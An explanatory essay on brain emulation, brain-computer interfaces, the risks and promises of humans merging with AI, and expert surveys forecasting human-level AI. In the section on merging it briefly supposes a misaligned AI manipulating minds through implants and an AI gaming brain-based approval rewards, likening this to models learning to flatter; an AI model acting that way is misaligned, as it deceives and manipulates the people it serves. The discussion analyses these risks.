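The mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, though AI has since made correction much cheaper. A human brain is more than 2,000 times as large as a mouse's, so imaging one at the same speed would take over 200,000 microscope-years. Faster kinds of microscopy would have to replace this method.

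Modelling is harder still, because a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. In a common simple model, a neuron's voltage $V$ changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_0) + RI,$$

and the neuron fires when $V$ reaches a threshold. The connectome shows which neurons contribute to the input current $I$. It doesn't directly give the strength of each contribution, the resistance $R$, the resting voltage $V_0$, the threshold or the time $\tau$ over which the voltage leaks away. Researchers can estimate these by recording a living brain, but nobody has yet recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, so researchers would have to learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

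Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, and models of the worm still reproduce only particular behaviours. Models of the fruit fly's brain have correctly predicted how some circuits respond during feeding and grooming, but they are far from reproducing everything a fly does.

Computing is probably the smallest of the three problems. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10 billion billion operations a second and 1–3 million gigabytes of memory. About 3,500 to 10,000 of the Nvidia chips they use for comparison would provide that much memory, and AI companies already run far more chips than that. The main difficulty is moving data between the chips fast enough. A model with more biological detail would need more computing power, memory and bandwidth.

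According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons is plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades" away. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could bring that date forward.

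### What could exist before superintelligence

If superintelligence arrives within five years, as some forecasters expect, nearly everyone will still be using only external tools. A few hundred or a few thousand patients might have implants that read speech and movement from brain activity. Neuralink took ten years from its founding to get permission for a pivotal trial. At that pace, Merge Labs would reach the same stage in the mid-2030s. Healthy customers would have to wait longer, because regulators accept more risk from devices that restore a lost ability, such as speech, than from devices that help healthy people type faster.

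AI could shorten these times. OpenAI expects it to speed up Merge's research, and better decoders can improve implants that people already have. Clinical trials will speed up less, because showing that an implant is safe for five years takes five years. Sensors worn outside the head avoid most of that delay, so they are the new form of interface most likely to spread by the early 2030s, though their signal will probably be much poorer.

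A two-way interface good enough to count as fusion has a reasonable chance of arriving before superintelligence only if superintelligence is at least fifteen or twenty years away. Human emulation probably needs longer. AI might do decades of neuroscience in a few years, but an AI able to do that would already be close to superintelligence. Emulated people are therefore more likely to come after superintelligence than before it, unless AI progress stalls or governments hold it back for decades.

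## Whether merging with machines protects humanity or endangers it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil, who all have ties to companies that build brain-computer interfaces, present merging with machines as a way for people to keep up with AI. Critics answer that merging could itself end humanity. Merging would create some of the dangers they describe, but others would exist anyway. A danger is specific to merging if it would remain even if AI itself were safe, and would disappear if nobody merged.

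Suppose a misaligned AI sends signals through people's implants to change their minds. Safe AI wouldn't do this, so the danger is just another form of losing control over AI. Now suppose an implant's coating slowly poisons the brain, and nobody notices until millions of people have the implant. That danger passes both parts of the test, but it wouldn't be existential unless nearly everyone had the implant.

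### The argument that merging protects people

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman called merging with machines "probably our best-case scenario". He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate the planet, and preferred "one team" whose members all care about each other. The alternative he saw was for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.

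In a September 2026 interview with Chinese state television, covered in 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), Musk said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. He said that people communicate at 100 bits a second at most and computers at a trillion, and compared an AI talking to a person with a person talking to a tree. Kurzweil, in remarks that Oreskovic reported the same month, described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI.

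Together these remarks suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Unaided people will fall far behind AI and lose their say over the future.
2. People who merge with AI will keep up with it.
3. Merged people will still have human aims.

If all three are true, some of the most capable minds will be on humanity's side. Nobody will have to work out how to give those minds human aims, because their human part will already have those aims.

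Many people who think about the singularity accept premise 1. Helgi Páll Helgason, an AI researcher surveyed by Emerj, said that people who didn't overcome their mental limits would be unable to guide events or even understand them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly argues that it is hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without a much closer fusion with machines. But people could be less capable than machines and still fare well. Patients do well with doctors who know far more than they do, provided the doctors act in their interest. Unaided people could be in the same position with AI if developers learn to make it safe, so premise 1 is most plausible if they fail.

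### Whether merged people could keep up

Zheng and Meister estimate that the human half manages only about ten bits a second, which is a problem for premise 2. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits a second amounts to picking one of 1,024 equally likely options every second. A fast typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, but each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the figure averages activities including speaking, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses are far faster. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye each send about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total.

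The slow step therefore seems to be in the brain itself, and Scientific American concludes that Musk would probably be disappointed even if his interface worked. Matt Angle runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial reason to prefer a higher number, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he also puts the limit below 50 bits a second.

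Musk's comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a computer's trillion bits a second, which are mostly raw data like the signals from the eye, against a person's ten, which represent choices. Reading speed is a fairer comparison. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 25 hours to read the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for one AI researcher's day of work, and an AI company can run thousands of such agents at once.

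Defenders can reply that these measurements all come from people using their ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans might exist and that nobody has measured it, but still expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. More electrodes give a clearer view of brain activity, which at first reduces errors and saves effort, but the person still has to form each intention and confirm that the machine has understood it. Transferring skills into the brain has a similar limit. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of particular hands, so another person couldn't simply receive it as a file, though Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to transfer.

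Another reply is that a few bits can control a great deal. A captain can turn a ship with two words, because the crew already knows what they mean. This is true, but it undermines the case for an implant, since people can speak or type a few bits without one. If directing a powerful AI takes millions of bits a second, a person can't supply them through any interface.

A better version of Musk's claim about alignment doesn't depend on fast communication. Jiang lists error signals and emotions among the things a high-bandwidth interface could read, and these might help an AI learn what people want from reactions they never put into words. But if developers rewarded an AI for producing signs of approval in the brain, it might learn to produce them without doing what people want, much as current models learned to flatter.

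Even if the human half of a merged system became faster, an AI with no human half could be faster still. In 2005, two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If AI research develops in the same way, a company that insists on using researchers merged with machines will lose to one that uses only AI.

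An emulated person would have no biological half to slow them down. A thousandfold speed-up would raise ten bits a second to ten thousand. But speed alone might not be enough against minds engineered for the task. Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks human minds could compete only by changing in ways that "would remove all relevant traces of humanity". Governments could instead forbid any AI that wasn't part of a merged person. But a ban strict enough to work would provide most of the protection whether or not anyone merged.

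### Whether the technology would arrive in time

If superintelligence is less than fifteen years away, two-way interfaces and emulation will probably come too late, for the reasons in the previous section. In 2017 Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were shaping what people did and felt, and that it might consist of people becoming close friends with a chatbot. This solves the timing problem by changing what "merge" means. Having a chatbot for a friend doesn't make anyone think faster, so this isn't the kind of merging that premise 2 needs.

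Altman later argued, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), that AI will speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces. He imagines a major breakthrough in materials one year, followed by true high-bandwidth interfaces the next. An AI that could do that would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, so people would have to make it safe before they could merge with it.

Merging would help most if AI progress stalled near human level for a few decades, or if governments held it there. People with good brain interfaces might then supervise AI better than people using keyboards, though much of the protection would come from the delay.

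### Whose aims a merged person would have

Premise 3 assumes that the human half stays in charge. Bashkansky, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on thought-to-text, describes an imaginary morning in 2027 that makes this doubtful. She reads charts while wearing a headband, and software turns her vague reactions into instructions and automatically sends them to an AI agent. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate, and the agent decides that one of her charts needs updating before the lunch.

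Bashkansky presents this as a natural extension of herself, and it may be in a case this harmless. But Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain while it is only one of several candidates, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. A decoded thought becomes the person's own message only when the person confirms it. Waiting for confirmation slows the person and machine to human speed. Without it, they can work much faster, but the machine makes more of the decisions, so premise 3 depends on the machine's aims after all.

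Human aims can be dangerous too. Altman worries about conflict between two species, but humans have fought many wars among themselves. A dictator who merged with a machine would still have human aims, and far more power to pursue them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, and predicts that billionaires would keep everyone else out. That prediction is speculative, since companies usually want as many customers as they can get. Ownership would still matter, because whoever controlled the hardware could pause, copy or delete the people running on it.

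### Does the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who try to merge with AI might die in the process, leaving behind something that merely believes it is them. Advocates of merging often reply that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue in another material. Schneider objects that a pattern can have copies. If a scan of someone's brain produces a digital twin and leaves the original alive, two beings have the same pattern, and they can't both be the original person.

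Gradual replacement is the hardest case for her side. Suppose that doctors replace 1% of Ana's neurons each month with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. They replace 860 million neurons a month, or about 330 a second, while she goes on with her life. After the first month she has the same memories, friends and worries, and almost everyone would agree that she is still Ana. The second month changes her no more than the first did. After 100 months she has no biological neurons left, and there was no month in which she obviously died.

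Chalmers used a similar case in his 2010 article to argue that people would survive. If Ana is the same person after each month as before it, she must be the same person at the end as at the beginning. The argument's weakness is that small steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough of them does.

Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of a person's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, and thought it absurd that the person would cease to exist at some exact percentage. In his view, once all the physical and psychological facts are known, there may be no deeper answer to whether it is still the same person. He thought people should care about psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention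 and character. Ana keeps all of that, so on Parfit's view she loses nothing that matters, whether or not philosophers call her the same person.

Replacing the neurons slowly doesn't settle whether the patient is still Ana. Suppose the doctors kept every removed neuron alive and, in month 100, reassembled them into a brain in a new body. This second woman has Ana's original neurons and also remembers being Ana. Someone who thinks a person is a particular living brain will say that she is Ana and that the other woman is a replacement. Chalmers's argument supports saying that Ana is the woman who never left home. For Parfit, both women have what matters, and it is a mistake to choose between them.

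The danger to Ana passes both parts of the test, because she might die even if a perfectly safe AI carried out the operation, and nobody would face that risk without merging. Her case also shows a conflict within the argument that merging protects humanity. Devices that exactly copy Ana's neurons won't make her any cleverer, though they might run faster. To compete with AI, she would need parts that work differently from her neurons, and each such change weakens the psychological continuity that gave her the best claim to have survived.

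### Consciousness could disappear unnoticed

Ana might also behave exactly as before while no longer feeling anything. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined undergoing the process himself. As chips replace his brain, his vision fades. He wants to tell the doctors that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

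Chalmers answered this worry in a 1995 paper on "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). If consciousness faded during the replacement, Ana would at some point see only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. She would be thinking clearly yet be completely wrong about her own experience. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but they walk into furniture, while Ana would do everything correctly. Chalmers considers this combination very implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

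His argument makes the loss of consciousness seem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the argument depends on a judgement about what is implausible. Schneider proposes a test in which doctors temporarily replace a brain area involved in consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether anything is missing. This could expose a poor chip, but a patient with a perfect chip would give the same answer whether or not the experience had gone, because the chip would send the same signals to the parts of the brain that control speech.

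The most serious danger specific to merging is that people who replace their brains with machines might lose consciousness permanently. Safe AI wouldn't remove this danger unless it could determine whether the replacements were conscious, a problem philosophers haven't solved. If everyone replaced their brain and consciousness was lost, human experience would end and nobody would be left to notice. Keeping part of the population biological would be an obvious precaution. It wouldn't show whether the others were conscious, but human experience would continue even if they weren't.

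### Competition among copied minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what might happen to digital minds that competed freely. Minds that spent time on friendship, art or play would be outcompeted by minds that only worked. Some might replace parts of themselves with standard modules that did the same job more efficiently, until nothing conscious remained. The economy could keep growing and producing impressive technology without any conscious beings to enjoy it.

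Hanson describes a less extreme version in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an "em" is an emulated person. Employers could copy the best workers as often as they liked, so wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running one more copy. If running an em costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week, an em who works 40 hours a week costs $4.20 for each hour of work. One who works 100 hours costs $1.68, so the employer would copy that one instead. Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people and to spend most of their waking hours working.

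Hanson doesn't see this as a catastrophe. He points out that most people in history lived near subsistence and still found their lives worth living, and that ems would inherit human feelings because they would be copies of humans. His reply is persuasive as long as ems remain close copies. Bostrom worries about what happens later, when competitors can edit minds and find that some of those feelings cost money. His remedy is a world authority strong enough to limit the competition, though this authority would need safeguards against becoming a tyranny.

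Safe AI wouldn't remove this danger, since the competitors would be people. The exploitation of copied people is specific to merging, but most of the danger would remain if nobody merged, because competition could still erode human values. Companies that use AI workers also face pressure to give up whatever isn't profitable, and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require emulated minds.

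### Tyranny through brain-computer interfaces

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces could make a totalitarian regime permanent. They would let a state monitor what its subjects think as well as what they say, and stimulate their brains to punish or remove dissent. Past dictators had to fear plots they couldn't see, but a regime that could detect the first rebellious thought and remove the desire to rebel might never face a plot. Rafferty (2021) stresses brain stimulation and says that earlier research had missed the risk entirely.

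The scenario requires cheap devices that can both read from and write to the brain, and most of the population would have to wear them. Today's implants are far from being able to read or write political opinions. Jiang's point about unconfirmed thoughts also applies, because people can imagine a rebellion without planning one. If 1,000 people in a country of 10 million were plotting, a detector that was right about 99% of people would catch 990 of the plotters but also accuse about 100,000 innocent citizens.

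A dictator might not mind if mind-reading implants were inaccurate. If everyone believes that the state can read their thoughts, mass punishment of the innocent could frighten people as effectively as accurate surveillance. Stimulation may also need less precision than mind-reading. Doctors have found that the electrodes they use to treat Parkinson's disease can change a patient's mood, and a regime that only wanted its subjects apathetic wouldn't need to know what they were thinking. Democracies could restrict implants to medical use, but the governments most likely to abuse them are the least likely to adopt such a rule.

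Obedient, well-behaved AI would not prevent this, and the method would be unavailable without interfaces, so the risk passes the test. But only the risk that interfaces add should be counted, because cameras, phones and AI informers could support a permanent dictatorship without touching anyone's brain. If such a regime had a 2% chance of arising without interfaces and a 3% chance with them, merging would add one percentage point of risk. Rafferty therefore calls interfaces a risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely. According to a published summary of the essay, the risk is significant even on conservative estimates, but any such estimate depends on two-way devices becoming cheap and common.

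### Brain research and unsafe AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that engineers might use findings from brain emulation research to build an AI with some of the brain's methods long before they could reproduce a whole person. This AI would have part of the brain's power without a particular human's character, and its designers might not understand why it worked.

The worry that brain emulation research could speed up AI is less important in 2026, because the leading AI systems were developed with little use of brain scans, and the emulation field is too small to speed up the AI industry much. In Emerj's older survey, only three of the 32 researchers expected brain-inspired designs to lead to the singularity.

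Bostrom's warning also fails both parts of the test. Brain-like AI would be harmless if developers knew how to make it safe, and medical research would continue to reveal how the brain works even if nobody ever merged. The warning is a reason for caution about publishing some neuroscience, but the risk comes from AI.

### Would a fully merged humanity be extinct?

Suppose that by 2200 everyone has chosen to have Ana's operation, and no biological humans are alive. The people who had it remember their childhoods, love their families and create new digital minds that they raise as children.

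Torres would call this the end of humanity, because they argue that uploaded minds would be different enough from biological people to form a new species. Torres also distinguishes technologies that improve the human condition from those that replace it, and says that Altman and others are pursuing replacement whether or not the public wants it. Greaves and Ord would want to know more about the new minds before calling the change a catastrophe.

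The disagreement comes from different ideas of what an existential catastrophe destroys: the human species, the people alive at the time, or the value that the future could contain. Usually all three survive or all three are lost, as in a nuclear war that killed everyone, but merging with machines can destroy some and preserve others.

| Outcome | Human species | People alive at the time | Value of the future |
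|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses gradual replacement and stays conscious | lost | kept for Parfit and Chalmers, perhaps lost for Schneider | kept |
| The same, but consciousness disappears | lost | lost | lost |
| Biological humans die out and leave happy digital minds with no memory of them | lost | lost | kept, on some views |
| A regime controls everyone's thoughts through implants forever | kept | alive, but perhaps no longer themselves | mostly lost |

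Ord's definition concerns humanity's long-term potential, so the first outcome is a catastrophe only if the merged population doesn't count as humanity's heir. The last is a catastrophe even though the species survives. By that definition, someone who only counted biological humans could see a catastrophe in the first outcome when there was none, and would miss the one in the last. Someone who values the species for its own sake, as many people value tigers, can reasonably reject the definition and regard the first outcome as a terrible loss.

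Emerj found that respondents who expected people to merge with machines were overwhelmingly optimistic about humanity's role afterwards, and explained that in this scenario machines don't replace people. Torres disputes that assumption, which some of those who hope for a merger share. Musk seems to have become more relaxed about machines replacing people. He long used "biological bootloader" as a warning about humanity's role, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

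A partial merger is more likely than a complete one. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now while at least some choose to "plug in". If merged people could keep up with superintelligent AI, premise 1 would apply to everyone who had declined to merge. They would fall behind merged people and depend on their goodwill, as they would otherwise have depended on the goodwill of machines.

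## When experts expect human-level AI

The time available to develop brain interfaces or any other safeguard depends on when AI reaches human level. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked experts when that will happen, and the answers have ranged from a few years to never. These answers depend on progress in AI, who answers, and how the question is worded.

### How the surveys work

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the experts were researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. The group's emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because a trial run had shown that payment brought in more answers.

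A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. For example, people with strong views about the future of AI might be keener to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept the invitations vague about the subject and found no bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people. So enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of the answers came from AI experts who had given this question little thought.

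Surveys can ask for the year in which the chance of human-level AI reaches, say, 50%, or ask how likely it is by a given year. The two questions should give matching answers, but they don't. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of the two. Those who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Naming probabilities also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people who are unsure tend to give low probabilities, but have to commit to a date when asked for the year of a 50% chance.

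AI Impacts then combines the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. A computer fits a smooth curve to the three points, which gives researcher $i$'s probability $F_i(t)$ that the event will have happened by any year $t$. The combined forecast is the average of all $N$ curves,

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t),$$

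and the headline date is the year in which $F$ reaches 50%. If three researchers give 90%, 50% and 10% for 2047, the combined forecast for 2047 is 50%.

The average can describe a view that nobody holds. If half the researchers were certain the event would happen by 2030, and the other half were certain it would happen in 2100, the combined forecast would stay at 50% for seventy years. The curves AI Impacts uses also eventually approach 100%, so they can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks the event might never happen.

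### Four surveys from 2012 to 2023

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take a survey on when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The people invited came from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

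The overall response rate was 31%, ranging from 10% in the Greek association to 65% at the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the answers. Many of the AGI conference participants were committed to building general AI, and they had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2048 for the philosophy conference and 2050 for each of the other groups.

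The median across all respondents was 2040, but the average was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would have raised the average by about 18 years while barely affecting the median. Müller and Bostrom excluded the seven people who ticked "never" from both figures.

Experts gave much more doubtful answers in 2006, but to a different question. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that they never would. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than carrying out most professions, so the contrast doesn't show that experts had become more optimistic by 2012.

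AI Impacts also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but set a higher standard for it than Müller and Bostrom did: unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about full automation of labour, when developers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions asked respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four other venues.

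| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Müller and Bostrom took the median of individual dates instead of averaging probability curves. If two researchers give a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a third gives 0%, the median date for a 50% chance is before 2040, but the average probability for 2040 is only 40%.

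The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the roughly fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The venues added to the 2023 survey don't explain the change, because researchers from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers that year as the full sample. Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey.

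Individual answers still differed greatly. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Since both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, some of the spread probably reflects general attitudes to technology more than knowledge of AI.

### Every task or every occupation?

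Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every part of a surgeon's work better and more cheaply than a surgeon could presumably do the surgeon's job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

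AI Impacts asked each researcher only one of the two questions, so respondents could answer without noticing the conflict. About 1,700 people answered the question about tasks, and 774 answered the one about occupations.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a delay of seven decades only if researchers thought a major disruption very likely. The occupation question also came after researchers had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

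The gap is much smaller at 10% probability. The combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Part of the larger gap at 50% may come from the method. Researchers asked for probabilities usually gave them for dates no more than 50 years ahead. Their forecasts beyond about 2073 come from a curve fitted to those answers, so the 2116 date is partly an extrapolation.

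AI Impacts also estimated a date by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assuming that progress would continue at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the task question than to the 93 from the occupation question. That slightly favours the earlier date, but reaching human level in one area of AI is easier than in all of them.

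The 2047 forecast therefore depends on how the experts were asked. The gap between the forecasts for the two wordings is much larger than the thirteen-year shift after ChatGPT, which drew far more attention. The shift is still informative, because AI Impacts kept both questions the same and the answers to both moved earlier.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts gave each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered it in 2023, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% put the chance at about even, and 47% thought it unlikely.

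For the other two questions, researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster (ten times faster, for instance) within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median estimates for the chance that machines would be vastly better or cheaper than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

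Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after human-level AI arrived. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. For thirty years, the median was 90% among participants in the AGI conferences and 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

Experts' views on what will follow human-level AI have barely changed, even though its expected date has moved. The medians for all three AI Impacts questions were the same in 2023 as in 2016, except that the median probability of vastly superior machines within thirty years of human-level AI rose from 50% to 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher does not expect an intelligence explosion but considers one a substantial possibility.

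However, the two-year questions may miss the most discussed kind of explosion, which is driven by software. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, so the two years begin only when machines can outdo plumbers and surgeons. A software-driven explosion could start when AI takes over AI research, which may happen years earlier. Someone who expected progress to speed up and then level off before machines could do all physical work could consistently give a low probability for the two years afterwards.

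### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, surveys the same panel of people repeatedly. The panel began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also has about 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of Wave 8 of the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

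In Wave 8, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote, the institute describes the target differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so the exact standard is a little unclear.

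The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the probability of AGI by 2050 is

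$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The panel's date for an even chance is therefore in the late 2050s. This date is only approximate because the calculation combines medians from different questions as if they were one person's forecast.

That is later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though the panel answered two and a half years afterwards and its AGI doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. The date may be later because the panel's definition requires that a company sell the system and that most of the panel recognise it as AGI. The mix of professions probably isn't the main reason, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in the panel's first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons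 between the groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20.

Asking the same people a question again is a better way to detect a change of mind. In mid-2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest, and although 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by as much.

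Panellists expected faster progress on narrower tasks. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expected that at the end of 2026 AI would reach that success rate on tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed.

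Experts disagree a good deal, which medians don't show. In the panel's first three waves, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts differ from one another.

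### A vote share mistaken for a probability

The institute corrected its account of an earlier question, which described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

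Critics raised two objections in November 2025. The first was that panellists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, so people who expected AI to stall had to choose it. A co-author of the report replied that the question asked only which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" included anything slower. That is a reasonable defence of the question. The second objection was to the published summary, which left out the words about the best match and so gave the impression that experts considered some version of the scenarios' impressive abilities almost certain.

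The other objection was more serious. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario when they looked back at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose Maria is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. She answers 23% for the rapid scenario, even though she sees no chance of it happening. Suppose David thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. He might also answer 23%, the weighted average of the two outcomes, or zero, the more likely one.

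The institute's researchers asked in this way because they can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well, whereas nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". They defended the probability wording at first but had changed the report by early December. It now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

The Wave 8 question about AGI also relies on panellists' future opinions, but it avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of them will agree. If their standards for AGI rise as AI improves, a majority might not agree until years after a system first meets the written definition.

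### AI safety leaders

People who work on reducing existential risk expect human-level AI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, surveyed people due to attend, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the automation only had to be feasible, whether or not it was adopted.

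The median date for a 50% chance was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Nobody gave a date later than 2045. Among the 48 people who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median date was 2030. Several said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs, and one estimated that this added one to three years.

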